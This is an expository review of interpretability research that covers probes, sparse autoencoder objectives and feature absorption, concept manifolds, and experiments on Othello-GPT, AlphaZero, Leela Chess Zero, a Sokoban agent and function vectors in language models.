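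In one experiment, a small network received four items and had to determine whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithms that compute these equalities fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared, and accuracy exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights, which had learned no comparisons. A second experiment tested language models on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the model has to name Juana. Only the larger trained models could do this, but nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size.

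The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. For one algorithm, which copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because those maps were too small. The maps for the mango sentences worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names that were not in the training set. This suggests testing maps on examples that differ from the training examples in the right way, since new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed the failure.

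Linear maps can miss a concept like "same", while unrestricted maps can find it even in a network with random weights. Nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map should be. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes and never settled it. Their proposals included measuring how easily a probe memorises arbitrary labels and penalising probes for complexity. Patching a whole activation needs no trained map, but it doesn't show how the activation holds the concept.

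### What the sparse autoencoder's objective favours

Sparse autoencoders are in one respect more flexible than linear methods. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a network that stores two concepts in one dimension, one as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. If both concepts are rare, a ReLU can recover their strengths almost perfectly, because it makes errors only when both are present. A purely linear reconstruction leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained. The gap grows when many concepts are active together. To recover every combination, a linear map needs a layer whose width grows nearly as the square of the number of active concepts, whereas methods that exploit sparsity can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number.

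Even with this flexibility, an SAE can't represent "same" in the pair (a, b) with a single entry. An entry is active when a linear score is positive, so by the argument above, none can be active in both "same" cases and neither "different" case. The sparsity penalty determines which entries the SAE learns. With four entries for a = 1, a = −1, b = 1 and b = −1, every activation needs two entries at strength 1, for a total of 2. With one entry for each of the four combinations, every activation needs one entry at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. The SAE would therefore learn the combinations, as in Smith's example of colours and shapes, and split "same" between two of them.

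Even a concept that has its own direction must compete for a place in the dictionary. Suppose it is present on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength m, and that its direction is perpendicular to all the others. If the dictionary lacks an entry for it, the squared error increases by m² each time the concept occurs. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, an entry therefore reduces the average error by

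p × m²

For a concept with p = 0.05 and m = 2, the saving is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. For a rarer but stronger concept with p = 0.001 and m = 3, the saving is 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, about 1/22 as much. If there is room for only one, the more common concept gets the entry.

The penalty, with weight λ, lowers the best strength for the entry to m − λ/2 and the net saving to p(m − λ/2)². If λ = 1, the savings in the example fall to about 0.11 and 0.006. An entry for a concept whose strength is below λ/2 saves nothing, however common the concept is.

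The calculation changes if the concepts overlap. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures this effect with a cross-term, which multiplies the overlap between two directions by the average product of their strengths. The cross-term is zero if the concepts never occur together. Suppose the rare concept above always occurs with the common one, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. An SAE that already has an entry for the common concept can rebuild a quarter of the rare one's squared strength by increasing that entry's activation. Ignoring the penalty, a separate entry for the rare concept then saves only 0.00675.

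These formulas don't include abstractness as psychologists measure it. Whether a noun is plural is quite abstract, but it matters all the time in English text, so a feature for it could easily reduce reconstruction error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. Justice comes up less often. Concepts are less likely to get their own feature if they are rare or faint, or if other features already account for most of their effect on the activation.

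### How specific features absorb general ones

General concepts pose another problem because they tend to occur together with more specific ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. Their main example involves a general feature for words that start with S and a specific one for the word "short". Whenever "short" is present, "starts with S" is too.

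If the two features have perpendicular directions g and s, each with strength 1, the natural way to rebuild the activation for "short" is to use both, for a total strength of 2. The SAE can instead replace s with a merged entry that points along g + s and rebuild the same activation with that entry alone, at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The general entry is then active on "snake" and "silver" but not on "short". A researcher who reads its top examples would probably label it "starts with S" without noticing the exception.

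Chanin and colleagues tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in a toy setting with four features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the SAE's first entry was active only when the first feature occurred without the second, and its second entry combined the two. They proved that this effect, called absorption, reduces the loss in such a hierarchy, and they found it in every SAE they tested on real language models.

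Switching to another sparsity rule doesn't necessarily help. Many SAEs use TopK, which keeps only the k most active entries instead of applying a penalty. Under TopK, the merged entry frees one of the k places. *C²R* (2026) proves, for two entries, that both TopK and the usual penalty favour absorption over the natural solution when reconstruction is equally good.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a more general condition, which is that no feature in an optimal dictionary for the penalised objective is active only when another one is. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a vehicle feature and a bicycle feature that is active only when the vehicle feature is. The condition also explains why general features in small SAEs often split in larger ones. For instance, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, can be replaced by separate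 features for the digits and letters in base64. Dorrell shows that as an ideal dictionary grows without limit, it comes to have an entry for every separate ray from the origin that contains data. A large SAE that contains only the specific features is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

This is a particular problem for abstract concepts, which often cover many kinds of cases. A feature labelled "deception" could be inactive on the kinds of deception that have their own features. The deception direction is still in the network, though, and a linear probe trained on suitable labels could find it.

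### Whether features are atomic

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that an SAE's features can be more than a product of its dictionary size, although the splitting results seem to suggest otherwise. They start from a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed list. They prove that this list is essentially unique if every combination of features occurs in enough variety and the directions are separated well enough to recover each combination from its activation. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once. They call the features on this list atomic.

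A real SAE is too small to contain all the atoms, and it is trained on only certain data. The authors prove that, if its sparsity is right, it should still recover the most prevalent atoms in that data, and should add rarer ones as it grows. They compare it to a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. If that person had a very small vocabulary, a single word for the combination might be useful, but separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more useful once either appears alone.

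The paper tests three predictions of the theory, using SAEs of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. First, many features of a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones, and about 70% of those in SAEs with around 4,000 entries did. Second, SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26% and 59% were shared, compared with at most 15% for an older method that does not look for sparse features. Third, very large SAEs should recover both general and specific features. In three hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, recovery of the general features got worse as the SAE grew and then improved again.

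That last result seems to conflict with Dorrell's condition, but the two theories concern different objectives. Dorrell's penalizes every unit of activity, while Peng and colleagues' allows up to K active features and penalizes only the error. Under the latter, merging two features gains nothing if K is already large enough to describe the activation naturally. How an objective enforces sparsity may therefore determine whether a general concept is preserved.

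The matches between SAEs are good evidence that their features are not arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the features are the network's own units, since SAEs with the same objective could also agree because they share biases. The theory also assumes that features are directions, so it gives no reason to expect SAEs to find a concept like "same" in the pair (a, b), which has no direction.

### Concepts that don't fit the dictionary's geometry

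Different SAE designs make different assumptions about where concepts lie. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these assumptions from the region in which each entry can be active. In a standard ReLU design, that region is one side of a hyperplane. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant in which an entry has to pass a threshold to be active. Both therefore assume that a hyperplane can separate each concept from the rest. TopK assumes that concepts lie at different angles from the origin. Because it always uses the same number of entries, it also assumes that each concept takes up the same number of dimensions.

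To test the first assumption, the team made clusters of points in two dimensions, some so close to the origin that no straight cut could isolate them. They scored each entry by F1, which combines how often the entry is right when active with the share of instances it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. The ReLU and JumpReLU designs reached 1 on a cluster far from the origin but never exceeded 0.5 on one near it. To test the second assumption, the team made five concepts that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK reconstructed a concept well only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions.

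Hindupur and colleagues then built a design called SpaDE, in which an entry's activity depends on the distance between the activation and a prototype point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and the tests mostly involved concepts that exclude one another. Each entry also covers the neighbourhood of one prototype, so SpaDE would presumably still split "same" into two features. Hindupur and colleagues argue that one SAE may miss a concept because of the concept's shape, and that a different SAE might find it. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

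Some concepts form a curve or a surface in a model's activation space. The days of the week lie roughly on a ring, and colours are arranged by hue and lightness. Researchers call such shapes manifolds, although they may not meet the strict mathematical definition. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports several in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of "Wednesday" to the centre of "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

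An SAE can represent a ring in more than one way. A ring lies in a flat plane, so a few entries that span the plane could together reproduce every position on it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. They proved that an idealised SAE achieves capture if the reconstruction is accurate, the right entries are in the dictionary and no two entries are too closely aligned. For a shape that needs k dimensions, this last condition means that the cosine between any two entries must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for the ring and 1/5 for a shape in three dimensions. Alternatively, each entry can cover a small stretch of the ring, much as a separate feature for each day would. Bhalla and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, dilution, in which many partly redundant entries are active at once and no small group accounts for the shape.

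The team tested this on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Capture was most common when about four entries were active at a time. Fewer active entries broke the shapes into pieces, and more led to dilution. In Llama, five types of SAE all tended towards dilution. When the shape represented calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. Together these features preserved the order of the years, which no single feature would have revealed.

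One solution is to find which features belong together. Features on the same manifold need not point in similar directions, and grouping them by direction failed. Grouping them with the Ising model, a statistical model from physics, worked better. It estimates which features become active together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other features. This recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for the uncertainty of a scientific measurement, which is a fairly abstract concept. However, the comparison of grouping methods used only three manifolds with three features each, and the authors consider the approach a workaround.

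### Concepts signalled by silence

Most of these methods look for something that becomes active when a concept appears. A network can also signal a concept with a normally active unit that turns off when the concept appears. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence and defines it causally, as a case where adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation.

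Such a unit is easy to build with one positive connection that keeps it active and one negative connection from a detector for the concept. For example, an image classifier could recognise an Irish setter partly by the setter's own features and partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. If researchers look at the images that activate the unit most, they will see setters but not the spaniel's snout that silences it.

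The paper proposes searching for inputs that make the unit as inactive as possible, measured before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. It also examines how images of other classes affect the "Irish setter" score, since those images contain the features that count against it. In a small hand-built network that detected rightward motion in the absence of leftward motion, the modified methods revealed the role of leftward motion, which the standard methods had missed.

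The experiments were on vision models, so they don't show how common such units are in language models. But anyone who labels SAE features from the texts that activate them most could make the same mistake. A linear probe avoids this problem because it can give the unit a negative weight.

### When training produces a direction

All these limits raise the question of why so many concepts have directions at all. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied it in a network simple enough for exact solutions. The inputs vary in shape (s = +1 for squares and −1 for circles) and colour (c = +1 for red and −1 for blue). The average activation for each of the four combinations can always be written as

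v₀ + s·v₁ + c·v₂ + sc·v₃

where each v is a fixed vector. The last term contains the product of shape and colour, so v₃ plays the same role as the coordinate ab in the earlier example.

Among red objects, going from circle to square changes the activation by 2(v₁ + v₃). Among blue objects, the change is 2(v₁ − v₃). If v₃ is zero, these are identical, and shape has a single direction that works for both colours. Otherwise they differ. Yang and colleagues measure the agreement by the cosine between them, which they call abstraction. If v₁ and v₃ are perpendicular, it equals

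α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of v₃ divided by that of v₁. If ν is 0.25, for instance, α is 0.6.

This affects how well probes generalise. Suppose that a probe learns to recognise squares from red objects only, and that a perfectly aligned direction would have an error rate of 2.3% on blue objects. Under the paper's approximation, the probe's error rate on blue objects is about 11.5% when α is 0.6 and 50% when α is 0. A probe could therefore be accurate on one kind of text and fail on another, even though both contain the concept.

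After long training, ν in the network becomes the square root of the product of its values in the inputs and in the targets, which are the outputs the network should produce. If either value is zero, α reaches 1 and the direction is perfectly consistent. If ν is 1 in the inputs and 0.04 in the targets, α ends at about 0.67. Starting with very small weights can keep α close to 1 for a long time before it settles at its final value. Extra layers bring that final value closer to the value of α in the targets.

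A linear probe would need the product term to read a relation such as "same", but that term is noise for a simple concept such as "shape". Simple concepts get clean directions when the product term is weak. In the linear networks studied, the term grows only if it is present in both the inputs and the targets.

Yang and colleagues proved that two common types of nonlinear unit cannot make the direction for a concept like shape more consistent at the point where they act, and generally make it less consistent. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the activations they measured. The directions for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as English versus Spanish, became more consistent, and probe accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. But nonlinear units can also help a network compute a concept, as when two ReLU units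 allowed a network to compute ab from a and b. For nonlinear networks, the theory covers only those with two layers, so it can't yet predict which relations a deep language model will turn into directions.

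## Experiments on networks trained to play games

Games are useful for testing which concepts a network represents, because their rules are known. A short program can compute the board position after any series of moves, so researchers can get as many correctly labelled positions as they want. They can also change the network's representation of the board and check whether its next move is legal on the changed board. Neither would be easy with a concept like justice, since people disagree about the labels and no rule determines what the network should do after such a change.

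### Othello and the colour of a disc

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, one playing black and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. The model learned to predict the next move from lists of moves, each named by its square, without being given the rules or told that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The team also trained a version without the games that begin with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all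 possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain the result.

A model that predicts legal moves this well presumably keeps track of the board. Li and colleagues tested this by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A powerful probe can sometimes compute a concept by itself, but this one was wrong over 25% of the time on the random network, so training must have made the board much easier to read. The team concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

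The researchers also tested whether the model used this representation. They adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the predicted moves with those that were legal on the altered board. The model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Without the adjustment, the average was 2.68. The method worked even on boards that no legal game could produce.

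A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same model. Instead of labelling each disc black or white, they labelled it "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was almost always right. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. The two papers' figures for black and white differ somewhat, but both show the same large gap.

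| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A linear probe fails to read a disc's colour for the same reason that it can't read "same" from the pair (a, b). Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 for an opponent's disc ("yours"), and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc is black when the product mt is +1 and white when it is −1. If the network has directions for m and t but not for their product, a linear probe can't read the colour, although a nonlinear probe can compute it. The 25% error rate fits this explanation. About half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that recognised empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would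 be wrong about a quarter of the time.

In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the more useful concepts for this task. The rules treat the two players alike, so the network can use a single method for both if it represents the board from the point of view of the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions, read only every other move, and therefore only one player's moves. The new directions also made the board much simpler to edit. Adding a single vector at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors, or to remove a disc with an average of 0.02.

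The network had directions for the contents of the board, but they represented discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white. Someone who had tried only the linear probe for black and white might have concluded that the network had no such directions. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The concept they found is also relational, because a disc goes from "mine" to "yours" whenever the turn passes, even if nothing happens to the disc. The relation still has a clear direction, which is good evidence that a relational concept can be easy to find.

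But the board representation was easy to find only with the right labels, and researchers had unusually good reasons to keep looking. They knew that the board determines which moves are legal, and the nonlinear probe had shown that the network contained information about the board. If a probe failed to find a concept such as deception in a chatbot, researchers might stop looking.

It can also be unclear which concept a direction represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's formula. Researchers can therefore easily defend the linear hypothesis by redefining the concept. In Othello, at least, the new definition could be tested, because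 it implied that adding the vector would correctly change the network's predictions of legal moves.

The result has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked even on a one-layer version of the model. *MetaOthello* (2026) extended the result to models trained on several variants of the game, although probes did slightly worse on these than on models that had learned only one. Because a probe could get many squares right without detecting any captures, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probe's 99% accuracy with the accuracy of predictions from a board on which no disc ever changes colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so it was also detecting the effects of captures.

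These probes use separate directions for each square, so finding "mine" at both A4 and H6 does not show that the network has a general concept of "mine". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) addresses this by treating squares and colours as distinct concepts and looking for what the separate directions have in common.

The model's representation of the board also doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. They suspect that the model also has shortcuts for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the represented board still changed the model's predictions in the endgame, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. Even when a network represents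 and uses a concept, some of its behaviour may have another cause.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Othello-GPT learned from random games, so its training did not reward strategy. AlphaZero instead learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human. Its neural network estimates the result of the game and gives each possible move a probability, which helps guide the search.

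In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the network alone. Many of their labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for concepts such as king safety and piece mobility. They added 116 concepts of their own, including whether a player has both bishops. For many of these concepts, linear probes did much better on the trained network than on the raw board or an untrained network. Accuracy began to rise quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. King safety is fairly abstract because it depends on the whole position, yet the network came to represent something close to it without any human examples.

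The probes were less informative about the later layers. Their accuracy often stopped improving about halfway through the network, and as AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to predict from AlphaZero's activations. The team also decomposed the activations without using labels, but they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate in deeper ones, even though the deeper layers were responsible for the stronger play. The paper describes these deeper representations as alien. That may be right, but the low accuracy is also consistent with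 a possibility the Othello results suggest, that the deeper layers contain concepts similar to the human ones and the labels are slightly wrong.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts that have no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that nobody had thought to probe for. They began with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play it liked best and some inferior alternatives. The researchers ran the positions in both lines through the network and looked for a vector v such that

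v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻

at every step t, where zₜ⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and zₜ⁻ the activation in the inferior one. A plan can also work by preventing something, in which case they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met all the conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the entries zero.

One of the layers they used has 16,384 dimensions. In such a large space, some vector will almost always satisfy a modest number of conditions, whether or not it represents anything. The method therefore depends on the next step, in which the researchers discarded most of the candidate vectors.

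They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and reasoned that it should be teachable. For each vector, they collected more positions in which it favoured AlphaZero's preferred line. They then chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved significantly more than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To check that the remaining concepts were new, the team tried to reconstruct each vector from directions typical of AlphaZero's games and from directions typical of human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

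Finally, the researchers tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
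| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. This is encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, so, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the players may have learned to look for odd moves in general. The earlier test on AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions, so it is better evidence that the examples of a concept have something specific in common.

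The concepts are hard to describe. In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept behind this move as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and add that any such label oversimplifies it. So a concept can correspond to a direction even if it has no name and no fixed appearance on the board. However, the teaching tests don't show that AlphaZero uses that direction to choose its moves. The method also assumes that concepts are linear, so it would miss any that are not.

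### Looking ahead without a search program

When a chess network sacrifices a knight, it may represent the checkmate that follows, or it may have learned that sacrifices tend to work in positions of that kind. In the second case, the aim of giving checkmate would be tacit. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They used only the engine's network, which chooses a move in a single pass without a search program. The network keeps a separate activation for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for where it stores information about a future move.

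The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that affected the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then patched the activation of one square at a time from the changed position into the original.

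Nothing has happened on h4 at the start of the puzzle, but its activation was important. In one of the later layers, patching the square where the player's next move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 across all the puzzles, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The most important other square, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one the team had changed, had an average effect of only 0.55.

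The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first one, from h4 to g6 in the example. This head has a table of 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the one relevant weight to zero reduced the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Removing this weight did much more damage than removing the other 4,095. A simple probe could also predict the player's next move after the current one with 92% accuracy.

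These results are hard to explain if the network only recognizes when sacrifices tend to work. They are probably the best evidence against the suggestion that the reasons for a chess network's moves are only tacit, because the researchers located part of the reason for a move and showed that the choice depends on it. But the researchers chose puzzles in which looking ahead was likely to matter, and all three results concern the best line of play. They don't show that the network compares many lines, as a search program does, or that it looks ahead in quiet positions.

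These experiments also don't cover the complete engine. In normal play, the search program in Leela or AlphaZero makes the final choice, playing the move it has examined most often. If that move differs from the one the network initially favoured, the network's activations for the current position may not contain the reason. The experiments therefore don't refute Smith's AlphaZero example, in which a preference comes from a search 200 moves deep. Such a reason can be partly recovered from the search program's record of which positions it reached and how it evaluated them, but a probe on the network would miss it. Some of the search's conclusions also end up in the network, because it is trained to predict which moves the search will favour.

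### Plans in a box-pushing game

Leela's training games come from a search program, so it may be less surprising that its network learned to look ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained without a search program. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of the effects of its actions. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps.

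Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Good play alone doesn't show this, because a large enough set of habits might produce the same moves. They therefore looked for two concepts that would be useful in a plan. The first was the direction from which the agent would next enter a given square, if it ever did, and the second was the direction in which a box would next leave that square. Both concepts are about the agent's own future behaviour, so researchers can determine the correct labels only by watching the rest of the game.

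Linear probes predicted both concepts far more accurately from the agent's activations than from the board. Each probe used only the 32 numbers in one layer that represented one square, so it could do little computation of its own. When the team drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the agent started with a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues report that they could also change the agent's behaviour by changing the plan in its activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites another paper, by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), as evidence of planning in Sokoban.

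This supports the argument, drawn from Fodor, that flexible behaviour usually needs an explicit representation. When the obvious route is blocked, the agent can find another, which appears in its activations before the agent follows it. But the probes found where each box was going, not the aim that this plan served, such as "solve the puzzle". Every game had the same aim, so there were no examples without it to train a probe on, and the agent may never have needed to represent it. An aim that never varies could plausibly be tacit, even in an agent that makes explicit plans.

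### A preference for playing safe

Dennett's chess program had a habit, bringing its queen out early, that nothing inside it seemed to represent. Sandmann and colleagues came close to testing directly for this kind of habit. They applied a technique called the logit lens to the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, to see which move it would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. In thousands of puzzles, which they called forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer chose the right move but the final layer did not.

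In a set of 8,648 puzzles that the network failed to solve, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and the network replaced the solution with a quiet move 68.3% of the time. The network was still looking ahead. The square of the follow-up move was still unusually important, and a probe could predict that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The network's estimate of the result was also better for the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution.

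To test this, they measured how the moves favoured at each layer would affect such things as king safety and threats from the opponent. If a layer gives move m the probability π(m), and the move changes king safety by Δ(m), then the layer's preference for king safety is

Σₘ π(m) Δ(m)

For example, if a layer gives a 75% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and a 25% probability to one that reduces it by 40, its preference is 15 − 10 = 5. Early and middle layers favoured aggressive moves, and later ones gave more weight to safety. The team then steered the network in the direction that most reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering with random vectors helped much less.

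It seems that training on these positions would not have produced the habit. When the researchers ran the search that produces the training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. They think that caution is sensible in most games, and that the network carries it over to rare positions where caution is wrong.

So the network has a strategic habit that a person could describe as "it thinks it should play safe", and this habit can override a solution that the network represents explicitly. It is still unclear whether anything in the network represents the habit itself. Sandmann and colleagues don't know whether or how the network represents safety, and they took their measures from Stockfish. Their steering vector doesn't resolve this, because they calculated it from the changes to the activations that would alter the choice of moves, and this method could produce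 a useful vector even if the caution came from many unrelated habits.

Tacit know-how of that kind seems to occur in other tasks too. Sandmann and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of a general procedure. A more direct test of Leela's caution would look at several kinds of cautious move, such as refusing a sacrifice, defending the king and avoiding an exchange. If one small change to the activations removed all of them, and a probe trained on some kinds could detect the others, that would suggest a common internal state. If each kind required a separate change, the preference for safety would be more like the early queen moves.

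## Experiments on relations such as "opposite", "same" and "next"

Relations between words are a fairly clean way to test for invariance. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, and so are "clean" and "dirty", so researchers can keep the relation the same while changing the words, the language and the question format.

### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a relation from a few examples, an ability known as in-context learning. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it will usually continue with "dirty", although nothing in the prompt names the relation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the model stores the task.

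They began with a crude test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the last token of many prompts about opposites, then added this average to the model's activation on a prompt that contained a new word but no examples. Adding it at one layer made the model give the opposite 24.3% of the time.

To find a more effective vector, they turned to the attention heads, of which GPT-J has 448. For each head, the team averaged its output over normal prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold, clean:", which no longer demonstrate the relation, and replaced that one head's output with its average from the normal prompts. The head's effect is

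P(correct answer with the head replaced) − P(correct answer without the replacement)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 10% to 30%, for example, the effect on that prompt is 0.2. This method is a form of activation patching that uses an average instead of the activations from a single run. The team averaged the effects over many prompts and tasks, took the ten heads with the highest scores, and added up their average outputs for each task. They called each sum a function vector.

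On six tasks, including opposites, past tenses and capital cities, the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. For the much larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J never continued with the word's opposite, but with the vector it did so 61.1% of the time. The vectors had much less effect in late layers, so they seem to start a computation in later layers rather than contain the answer.

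Other researchers have extended the method. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores heads this way across 37 tasks, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a vector from each prompt separately, and *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the idea to models that also process images.

All the prompts used to produce and test the vector required GPT-J to write a word. The vector could therefore stand for "write the opposite word here", which is narrower than the relation "opposite", so these results don't establish that GPT-J has a direction for the relation itself.

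### Scoring heads by similarity

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They presented each relation in three ways. For opposites, they used prompts with English words, prompts with French words, and multiple-choice questions answered with a letter. They did much the same for categories ("table" goes with "furniture") and for translation. Each version had 50 prompts, and each prompt had five examples.

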